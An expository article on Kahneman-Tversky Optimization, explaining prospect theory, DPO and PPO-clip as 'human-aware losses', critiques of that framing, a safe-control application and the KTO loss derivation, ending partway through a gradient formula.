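# Human-aware losses and the prospect-theoretic design of KTO

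## What is prospect theory, and what has it to do with training language models?

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on answers that people have marked simply as good or bad. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) modelled the method's loss, the quantity that training reduces, on prospect theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this account of how people make risky choices in 1979 and extended it in 1992. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues also claimed that established training losses, which other researchers had derived on quite different grounds, already contain a model of how people value things, and that this partly explains why those losses work.

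### From examples to preferences

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a large corpus teaches it to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers then teach it to answer requests by collecting prompts with suitable answers and training it to predict those answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns only to produce the response. The model therefore learns to imitate every answer in the data, and SFT cannot use the information that an answer is poor or that one decent answer is better than another.

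Methods that do use such judgements usually start from two copies of the fine-tuned model. One copy, the policy, keeps learning. For a prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible answer y, so it amounts to a probability distribution over answers, written π_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. The other copy, the reference model π_ref, normally stays frozen and gives a fixed mark from which to measure the policy's changes. The measure for a single answer is its implied reward:

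$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The logarithm is natural, so the reward is in nats. If training doubles the probability of an answer, the answer's implied reward is log 2, or about 0.69 nats; if training halves the probability, the reward is about −0.69. Anyone with access to the two models can compute this reward without human input.

Averaging the implied reward over answers drawn from the policy gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has shifted to 0.8 and 0.2. The implied rewards are then 0.47 and −0.92 nats, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.19 nats. KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same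 probabilities and positive otherwise.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that ChatGPT made famous, begins with comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which leaves a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. To turn these picks into numbers, developers typically use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and makes the probability of a pick depend only on the difference between two scores:

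$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the person picks each half the time. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other is picked 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 3 higher is picked 95 per cent of the time.

Preference training has relied on a theory of human behavior from the start, because Bradley-Terry is an explicit model of how people choose. In this model, a person gives each answer a single score and picks the lower-scored answer more often the closer the two scores are. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the predicted choices, so the scores have no natural zero. They show which of two answers is better, but not whether either is any good. Ethayarajh and colleagues have in mind a different theory,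 about how much an outcome is worth to a person and how that worth changes on either side of a neutral point.

The rest of RLHF builds on the scores. Developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs a score for a prompt and an answer, by making the recorded picks as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

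where D is the set of prompts and r_φ the reward model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a charge for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its rate. Without that charge the policy could raise its score at the expense of qualities that the reward model captures badly, such as grammatical text. The published recipe for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor at OpenAI, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for this last stage, by Lambert's account. Developers traditionally run the last stage with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples fresh answers from the policy, scores them and updates the policy. Sampling is slow and the training is often unstable.

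Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids both the sampling and the separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy: it equals β times the implied reward, plus β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is out of the question. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and the Z(x) term, being the same for both, cancels. Putting the difference into the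 Bradley-Terry formula leaves the DPO loss, in which r_θ is the implied reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,\big]\Big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss on a pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 if training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. It falls by the same amount if training lowers them by 5 and 15 nats respectively, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

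Preference training is no longer as central as it was when KTO appeared. Lambert describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### How people value gains and losses

The standard economic theory of risky choice, expected utility, treats a gamble as a set of possible final states of wealth. A person attaches a utility to each state, multiplies it by the state's probability and adds up the results. Kahneman and Tversky found that people depart from this theory in regular ways, and proposed prospect theory to describe what they do instead. KTO draws on the later version, which Tversky and Kahneman set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) as a description of how people choose, not of how they should.

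In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often the status quo, and a change of wording can shift that point. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, asked respondents to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes against it. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When a second group read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, only 22 per cent chose it, although the outcomes were identical. The first wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so the 200 people saved count as a gain, while the second sets it at no deaths, so the 400 deaths count as a loss.

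People become less sensitive to changes in a gain or loss the further it is from the reference point. Gaining 200 dollars instead of 100 feels like a bigger improvement than gaining 1,200 instead of 1,100, and the same pattern holds for losses. This makes people cautious about gains, so a large majority prefer a sure 800 dollars to an 85 per cent chance of 1,000, although the gamble is worth 850 on average. It also makes them take risks when facing losses, and a large majority would rather risk an 85 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars than lose 800 for certain.

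People also weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky report that most of the undergraduates in one sample refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put these three properties into one value function. For an outcome z and a reference point z₀, let d = z − z₀ be the size of the gain or, if negative, of the loss. Its felt value is

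$$v(d) = \begin{cases} d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for gains } (d \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for losses } (d < 0) \end{cases}$$

An exponent α below 1 flattens the curve in both directions, and a multiplier λ above 1 makes it steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both parameters by recruiting 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions at a computer choosing between gambles and sure sums. They used these choices to work out the sum that each student treated as equal to each gamble, then fitted the parameters separately for each student. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25.

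A coin toss that wins or loses 100 dollars has an expected value of zero. With the reference point at zero, winning has a felt value of 100 to the power 0.88, or about 57.5, and losing has a felt value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. Ignoring any distortion of the probabilities, the toss has a felt value of 0.5 × 57.5 − 0.5 × 129.5, or about −36. A sure loss of about 23 dollars has the same felt value, so a person with the median parameters would pay up to that much to avoid this fair bet.

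The shape of the curve is more reliable than the two numbers. When the students were asked what gain would make an even chance of losing 100 dollars acceptable, their median answer was 202 dollars, but the median curve alone implies about 251. Tversky and Kahneman focused on the qualitative pattern and offered the parameters as a compact description of the data. The pattern was strong, with all 25 students mostly avoiding risk for gains and mostly seeking it for losses when the probability was one half or more.

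The value function accounts for only part of that behaviour. Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are, and moderate and large chances as smaller. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, nearly three times its expected value, and an even chance of 100 dollars at only 36. The curvature of the value function alone would lower the value of the even chance from its expected 50 dollars to about 45. Most of people's caution about this gamble therefore comes from how they weigh the probability rather than how they value the money.

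### From dollars to nats

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the theory to language models by replacing money with the implied reward of an answer, measured in nats. The reference point becomes a level of implied reward. If that level is 1 nat, an answer at 3 nats is a gain of 2, and the 1992 curve gives it a felt value of about 1.8. An answer at −1 nat is a loss of the same size, with a felt value of about −4.1. Roughly speaking, a loss function counts as human-aware if it applies a value function to the implied reward minus a reference point. KTO keeps the S-shape but replaces the power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with a logistic curve.

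It is odd to treat a ratio of probabilities as something a person gains or loses, and the justification comes from the algebra behind DPO. For the policy that solves the RLHF objective, β times the implied reward equals the true reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, those with higher implied rewards are therefore the ones people value more. But the equality holds only for that ideal policy. Partway through training, the implied reward measures how much the policy has changed its probability for an answer, while the person who labelled the answer saw only the text. An answer can therefore move from loss to gain without anyone's opinion of it having changed. The term that depends on the prompt also matters, because it shifts the rewards of all answers to that prompt up or down together, and a theory of gains and losses depends on where zero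 lies. In DPO the term cancels, because DPO compares two answers to the same prompt.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the curve's parameters, 0.88 and 2.25, from choices about money. Applying a curve of that kind to nats is an analogy, and only the performance of the resulting models can justify it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues leave probability weighting out of KTO, arguing that people never see a language model's full distribution over answers. KTO therefore takes only the value function from prospect theory. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later returned to probability weighting in *Humanline*.

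## What makes a loss human-aware, and why do DPO and PPO-clip qualify?

Ethayarajh and colleagues set out the exact conditions for a human-aware loss (HALO) in Definition 3.4 of the KTO paper, which they have revised since February 2024. In the current text, a loss f depends on two models, the policy and the reference model, and on a dataset D of prompts and answers. It is a HALO if it has the form

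$$f(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[\,r_\theta(x,y')\,]\big)\Big] + C_D$$

with the implied reward now carrying an extra factor:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The normalising factor l(y) is a positive number that rescales the implied reward. It is 1 in KTO and β in DPO. Because l may depend on the answer, a designer could also set it to one over the answer's length. The reward would then be an average per token, and long answers wouldn't get large rewards through length alone.

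The reference point is the average implied reward under Q, a probability distribution over answers to the same prompt. In the earlier example, the policy's two possible answers have implied rewards of 0.47 and −0.92 nats. If Q is the policy, the reference point is the KL divergence, 0.19 nats, and the first answer counts as a gain of 0.28. If Q puts all its weight on the second answer, the reference point drops to −0.92 and the first answer counts as a gain of 1.39. Q is the only ingredient that may change with the two models that go into the loss.

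The value function v turns the gain or loss into a subjective value. The current definition requires only that v never decreases, so a higher implied reward never makes an answer worth less.

The sign of the coefficient a determines whether training raises or lowers the value of an answer. Because training reduces the loss, a must be negative for good answers, whose value should rise, and positive for bad ones, whose value should fall. Its size can differ from 1, and in KTO it also includes the weight of the example. The constant C_D depends only on the dataset and has no effect on training. Including it in the definition lets a loss qualify even if its designers added a fixed amount to it, for instance to keep it above zero.

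### A test that some losses fail

The definition implies a quick test. Suppose the policy and the reference model are the same model. Every probability ratio is then 1 and every implied reward is log 1, which is zero. The average of zeros is zero under any Q, so every example sits exactly at the reference point, and the loss comes to

$$f(\pi,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[a_{x,y}\,v(0)\big] + C_D$$

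Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the model, so if a loss is a HALO, using the same model as both the policy and the reference must give the same number for every model. A loss that gives different numbers for different models is not a HALO, regardless of the value function or reference point chosen. A loss can pass this test and still lack the required form.

The loss used in conditional supervised fine-tuning (CSFT) is not human-aware because it doesn't include the reference model. Developers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each answer in the training data and fine-tune the model to predict the answer given the marker. When people later use the model, the developers supply the "good" marker. The loss on an example is −log π_θ(y | x, marker), so a model that gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, whatever probability the reference model gives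 that answer. The ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss is not human-aware for the same reason.

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses pairs, like DPO, but it fails too. Its main term is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where δ is a margin that the developers choose. The term falls to zero once the policy's log-probability for the preferred answer exceeds that for the rejected one by δ. With δ at 1, a model that finds the two answers equally likely has a loss of 1, while a model that finds the preferred answer three times as likely has a loss of 0, because log 3 is about 1.1. SLiC also has a second term, an ordinary fine-tuning loss that keeps the policy from drifting, and this term fails the test as CSFT does.

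The test distinguishes losses that measure changes relative to a reference model from those that measure the policy's probabilities directly. DPO and SLiC both compare a preferred answer with a rejected one, but DPO first subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each. SLiC doesn't, so it fails the test, though it can still work well. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found in *SLiC-HF* that it significantly improved on fine-tuned models in a summarisation task and was competitive with an earlier PPO implementation, while being much simpler to implement.

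### DPO

In Theorem 3.5, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and PPO-clip are HALOs. They treat DPO's rejected answer as part of the input, because each DPO example contains two answers and the definition of a HALO allows only one. The input becomes the pair (x, y_l), and the answer under evaluation is y_w. The policy still assigns probabilities from x alone, and the rejected answer only sets the reference point.

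The remaining choices follow easily. The normalising factor is β, and Q puts all its weight on the rejected answer, so the reference point is the rejected answer's own implied reward. The value function is log σ, the coefficient is −1 and the constant is zero. Substituting these into the definition gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each implied reward already contains the factor β, so this is the DPO loss on one pair. The logarithm of σ always increases, so it qualifies as a value function.

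The proof mistakenly gives the loss as 0 when the two models are equal. It is actually −log σ(0), which is log 2 or about 0.69. The theorem still holds because the test only requires the loss to be constant in this case.

The curve log σ shares some features with the one that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about money in 1992. Gains flatten out, adding at most 0.69 to the curve's value at the reference point, while losses keep growing almost linearly, so large losses outweigh large gains. A gain of 2 (after multiplying by β) adds 0.57 and a loss of 2 subtracts 1.43. For a gain or loss of 5, the figures are 0.69 and 4.31. Near the reference point, log σ is equally steep on both sides, whereas the 1992 curve has a kink there.

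DPO's value function departs from prospect theory more for losses than for gains. People in Kahneman and Tversky's studies gambled to avoid a sure loss, which requires a value function that flattens as losses grow. DPO's gets steeper. It gives a sure loss of 2 a value of −2.13 and an even chance of losing 4 or nothing an average value of −2.36, so someone with this value function would take the sure loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the utility functions implied by existing loss functions differ from those in the prospect theory literature, and this difference is part of their case for KTO.

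### PPO-clip

In each round of PPO, the algorithm gives every token in the freshly sampled answers an advantage A, an estimate of how much better or worse that token turned out than the policy's typical choice at that point. The algorithm then takes several training steps on the same batch. In Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the policy's change during these steps enters through the ratio q between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the copy that generated the batch. Simply maximising q times A would encourage the policy to go as far as it could, and repeated steps on that objective often caused destructively large updates. PPO-clip limits the incentive:

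$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(q\,A,\;\text{clip}(q,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

The clip function leaves q unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer endpoint.

To fit PPO-clip into the definition, Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the update on a single batch and treat the sampled tokens and their advantages as fixed data. Each example is one token, and its input is the prompt plus all the tokens before it. The reference model is the copy of the policy that generated the batch. PPO replaces this copy every round, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF uses a frozen model. The token's implied reward is log q.

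The loss depends on q alone, so the reference point has to be exactly zero, but neither of the obvious choices for Q makes it zero. Averaging log q over the current policy's choices gives a KL divergence, which is zero or more, and averaging over the old policy's choices gives the negative of another KL divergence, which is zero or less. The proof therefore mixes the two distributions in the proportion that makes the average zero. If the two answers in the earlier example are treated as two possible tokens, their average implied reward is 0.19 under the current policy and −0.22 under the reference model. A mixture of 54 per cent current policy and 46 per cent reference model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34, which brings the average to zero.

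With the reference point at zero, the gain or loss z is just log q. For a token with a positive advantage, the coefficient is −1 and the value function is

$$v(z) = A\,\min(e^{z},\,1+\varepsilon)$$

For a token with a negative advantage, the coefficient is +1 and the value function is

$$v(z) = |A|\,\max(e^{z},\,1-\varepsilon)$$

Both functions are non-decreasing, so DPO and PPO-clip both qualify. PPO-clip also passes the test when the two models are equal, because all the ratios are then 1 and the loss is minus the average advantage, which the batch fixes.

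Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. The objective (the loss with its sign reversed) then stops increasing once the probability ratio rises to 1.2 for good tokens or falls to 0.8 for bad ones. These limits are log ratios of 0.18 and −0.22 nats. The table shows how much the objective changes when a token's probability moves away from its starting value.

| Ratio q | Implied reward (nats) | Good token, A = +1 | Bad token, A = −1 |
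|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +0.18 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | +0.41 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

Improvement adds at most 0.2 for either kind of token, whereas a change in the wrong direction is not clipped. For large changes, this resembles loss aversion. Inside the clipping range, gains and losses are nearly symmetric, and for a good token gains are slightly larger, since a rise of 0.1 nats adds 0.105 and a fall of 0.1 nats subtracts 0.095.

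The negative-advantage branch is steeper for losses. Raising a bad token's log-probability by 0.69 nats adds a penalty of 1.0, twice the penalty for lowering a good token's by the same amount. The penalty for making a good token less likely flattens out and never exceeds 1, much as prospect theory's diminishing sensitivity predicts, but the penalty for making a bad token more likely grows increasingly steep, which is the opposite pattern.

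### How the definition changed

The February 2024 version defined rewards more loosely and the value function more strictly. The reward could be any adjustable function of a prompt and an answer, whether or not it involved a reference model, and the reference point could average over prompts as well as answers. The value function had to be non-decreasing, and concave for gains, meaning it could never grow steeper as gains increased.

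Under those rules, Ethayarajh and colleagues counted the main term of SLiC as a HALO, but not its fine-tuning term. They took the policy's log-probability as the reward and the rejected answer as the reference point. The value function was min(0, z − δ), which rises until the gain reaches δ and is flat afterwards. A later version of the definition required the reward to be the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, so SLiC no longer qualified. *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, a set of lecture slides by Ethayarajh, presents this version, which still required the value function to be concave for gains and allowed only +1 and −1 as coefficients.

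The current definition no longer requires concavity for gains, a condition PPO-clip doesn't meet. For a good token, the value between 0 and 0.18 nats follows e^z, which gets steeper as z grows. The February 2024 proof listed PPO-clip as a HALO anyway. It also gave bad tokens a value function that falls as the implied reward rises, which broke the rule that values must not decrease. Moving the minus sign from the value function into the coefficient fixes this. The old proof was also less exact about the reference point. It relied on the argument that tokens after the end of an answer bring no advantage, so the two models should nearly agree on them and the average should be close to zero. The mixture in the current proof makes the average exactly zero.

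With these repairs the theorem is sound, but it covers a much wider class of losses. None of the three versions required loss aversion, and diminishing sensitivity, which concavity had loosely represented, is no longer required either. A straight line, the value function of someone indifferent to risk, now clearly qualifies. It arguably did before, since mathematicians usually count a straight line as concave. A curve that keeps getting steeper for gains also qualifies. The reference point is the only feature of prospect theory that every HALO must have, and the proof for PPO-clip chooses Q only to put that point at zero.

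### From a mathematical form to a claim about people

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain in a footnote that they coined "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware", which describes algorithms designed to take account of the machine that runs them, for instance the speed of its memory. The analogy suggests that a loss is human-aware if its shape reflects, even partly, how people value outcomes.

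Later descriptions make stronger claims. In the slides, Ethayarajh writes that the best-performing losses "capture key cognitive biases in human decision-making". Liu and colleagues say the KTO paper formally proves that DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO "encode a prospect theoretic model of utility". (GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt.) On this account, the losses differ only in the shape of the value function and the distribution used to set the reference point. Liu and colleagues also interpret clipping as a distortion of perceived probability.

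Theorem 3.5 covers DPO and PPO-clip, and KTO meets the definition by construction. GRPO uses the same clipping, so the argument should carry over to that part of its loss, but GRPO also has a KL penalty towards a third model, which the definition doesn't accommodate. The word "encode" is a more serious problem, because the theorem only establishes that these losses can be written in a certain form. Whether that form describes what people value is an empirical question, and the proof uses no data about people.

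The same loss can have more than one value function. In the proof for DPO, the preferred answer is under evaluation and the rejected one sets the reference point. Swapping their roles and changing the coefficient to +1 gives the value function log(1 + e^z). This function never decreases either, so it is an equally valid way to write DPO as a HALO, and it gives the same loss for every pair. But its curve flattens for losses and steepens for gains, which is roughly the reverse of log σ. The old concavity requirement would have excluded it. Under the current definition, DPO does not imply a single human value function.

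Two losses can also train a model identically even though only one of them is a HALO. Adding log π_ref(y | x) to the ordinary fine-tuning loss on an answer, −log π_θ(y | x), doesn't affect training, because the reference model is frozen. But the sum is minus the implied reward, so it fits the current definition with a linear value function, a coefficient of −1 and the mixed Q from the PPO-clip proof. Membership in the family therefore can't by itself explain why DPO or PPO-clip should do better than fine-tuning. Any explanation has to come from the particular value function and reference point.

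The people who designed these losses had other reasons for their shape. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents DPO as "a simple cross-entropy loss", the standard loss for training a classifier, used here to predict which answer a person preferred. Its curve comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Schulman and colleagues made PPO-clip asymmetric because they were cautious about their own estimates. The clipped objective is a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one because it ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

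"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested clipping by training controllers for seven simulated robots, with no human judgement involved. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or any penalty, 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and 0.74 for the best version that used a KL penalty instead. Clipping helped there because it kept the updates small, and that explanation applies equally well to language models. Clipping could also help by matching human psychology, but the shape of the loss isn't evidence that it does.

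Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which HALOs generally did better than other losses. Their framework has been useful in practice because it draws attention to two choices that designers had tended to leave implicit, the reference point and the shape of the value function on either side of it. KTO came from making those choices deliberately. Ethayarajh lists two basic questions as open. One is what a value function made specifically for language, health or finance would look like. The other is whether the choice of loss affects task performance at all once there is enough data.

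### A use outside language models

The definition has served as a template for training simulated robots and vehicles. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train controllers using only a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their data consist of pairs of short stretches of behaviour, with a judgement of which stretch in each pair did the task better and a label marking each stretch as safe or unsafe.

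Gong and colleagues build a loss much like KTO's for the safety labels. The score of a stretch of recorded steps is the sum, over those steps, of β times the log-ratio between the new controller's probability for the action and a reference controller's, with later steps discounted. The reference point is the average score over the recorded data. A logistic curve turns the difference between the score and the reference point into a value, and separate weights for safe and unsafe stretches represent loss aversion. Gong and colleagues restate the HALO definition with a coefficient of +1 for desirable answers and −1 for undesirable ones. Those signs would push training in the wrong direction, but the loss they use has the correct signs.

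They also interpret the same expression without prospect theory. The output of the logistic curve can be read as the probability that the controller correctly classifies a stretch as safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, learns from the preferences while requiring this probability to average at least δ. In the BallRun task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 1.94 to 0.09, where anything below 1 counts as safe, but also reduced the reward from 0.35 to 0.19.

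Over four tasks from the BulletGym collection, PreSa had an average safety cost of 0.29 and an average reward of 0.28. A rival method that first learns separate models of reward and cost had a higher average reward, 0.53, but its average cost of 1.71 was well above the safe limit. PreSa exceeded the limit in three of the ten tasks reported from another collection, SafetyGym. Gong and colleagues also tried a more direct copy of KTO, which trains on a single label, marking a stretch as good only if it was both safe and preferred. On the four BulletGym tasks, it averaged a reward of 0.06 and a cost of 1.70. They attribute its low rewards to the labels, since many stretches marked as good were safe but only slightly better than the ones they were preferred over.

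## How is the KTO loss built?

Ethayarajh and colleagues built the KTO loss by taking the value function that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had fitted to students' choices about money and replacing its parts one at a time. For the median student, the exponent was 0.88 and the loss-aversion multiplier λ was 2.25.

### Replacing the parts of the 1992 curve

KTO first drops the exponent from the prospect-theoretic value function, because it makes training numerically unstable. If d is the distance from the reference point, the slope of d to the power 0.88 is 0.88 times d to the power −0.12, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. Wakker and Zank (2002), in *A simple preference foundation of cumulative prospect theory with power utility*, interpret this infinite slope as extreme sensitivity to changes near the status quo. That may describe people well, but KTO normally starts with a policy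 identical to the reference model, so every example begins where the slope is infinite.

KTO replaces the power curve with the logistic function σ, which has the same S-shape. It is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions, so it keeps diminishing sensitivity for both gains and losses. Unlike the power curve, it has no kink at the reference point, because σ is equally steep on both sides.

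The logistic function also has a scale, which the power curve lacks. Tversky and Kahneman found that the sums their students treated as equal to a gamble grew roughly in proportion to the stakes, and in their theory only a power function produces that pattern. A power curve with an exponent of 0.88 flattens slowly, and its slope at 100 units from the reference point is still 57 per cent of its slope at 1 unit. The logistic function is confined between 0 and 1 and flattens almost completely, so KTO needs a setting, β, to determine how many nats from the reference point count as far away.

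Since σ treats gains and losses alike, KTO models loss aversion with two weights, λ_D for answers labelled desirable and λ_U for answers labelled undesirable. In prospect theory, λ applies to outcomes below the reference point, but KTO assigns its weights by label, so a desirable answer has the weight λ_D even when its implied reward is below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this difference to disappear by the end of training, when desirable answers should all lie above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. Both weights are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion.

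Implied reward then replaces money, and the average implied reward of the policy's own answers to the prompt becomes the reference point. This average, the KL divergence, has a useful property. For the ideal policy π*, subtracting the average over answers to the same prompt removes β log Z(x), the term that separates the true reward r* from β times the implied reward:

$$r^*(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r^*(x,y')\big] = \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

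KTO therefore doesn't need DPO's second answer if the reference point is calculated for the same prompt. In practice, KTO uses a rough estimate of the reference point shared across a batch of examples, so the cancellation is only approximate.

### The full formula

With the replacements in place, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

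where r_θ is the implied reward, with no extra factor, and z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the prompt x.

The term λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label, and only keeps the loss from going below zero. Training recalculates z₀ as the policy changes but treats it as a constant within each step, so no gradient flows through it.

Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is 2 nats and both weights are 1. A desirable answer with an implied reward of 5 nats is 3 nats above the reference point, and its loss is 1 − σ(0.3), or about 0.43. A desirable answer with an implied reward of −30 nats is 32 nats below it, and its loss is 1 − σ(−3.2), or about 0.96. If the same two answers were labeled undesirable, their losses would be about 0.57 and 0.04. An answer exactly at the reference point has a loss of 0.5 under either label.

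The undesirable branch seems to break the definition of a human-aware loss, because its value falls as the implied reward rises. An identity solves the problem. Since σ(−u) equals 1 − σ(u), the loss on an undesirable answer is simply λ_U σ(βz), where z is the implied reward minus the reference point. The whole loss can then use one increasing curve:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[a_{x,y}\,\sigma(\beta z)\big] + C_D, \qquad a_{x,y} = \begin{cases} -\lambda_D & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ +\lambda_U & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

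The KTO loss has the form required of a human-aware loss. The normalising factor l(y) is 1, the distribution Q is the policy, the value function is σ(βz), and the constant C_D is λ_D times the share of desirable examples. KTO also passes the test in which the policy and reference model are identical. Every z is then zero, so the loss is half the average weight, or 0.5 by default, regardless of which model is used.

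The February 2024 version looks different. It put β inside the reward, kept the weights outside the value function as w(y), and averaged the reference point over prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[w(y)\,(1 - v(x,y))\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_{\text{ref}}\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \sigma\big(z_{\text{ref}} - \beta\,r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

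$$z_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x')\big)\big]$$

Moving β and the weights into the value function doesn't change the arithmetic. Ethayarajh and colleagues did it to make KTO easier to compare with the 1992 function. The change to the reference point matters more in theory. They originally proposed that people judge an answer against all the prompts and answers they have seen. But an average over many prompts doesn't cancel the term that belongs to one prompt, and the current definition of a HALO only allows an average over answers to the same prompt. The current text therefore defines z₀ for each prompt and uses other prompts to estimate it. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation page for the widely used training library TRL, still keeps the weights outside the value function, though it writes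 β as the current paper does.

### What a single example does to the model

The gradient of the loss shows how an example changes the policy. The slope of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The reference model is frozen and training holds z₀ fixed, so only log π_θ(y | x) depends on the parameters. The gradient for one example is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y) = d(y)\;\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

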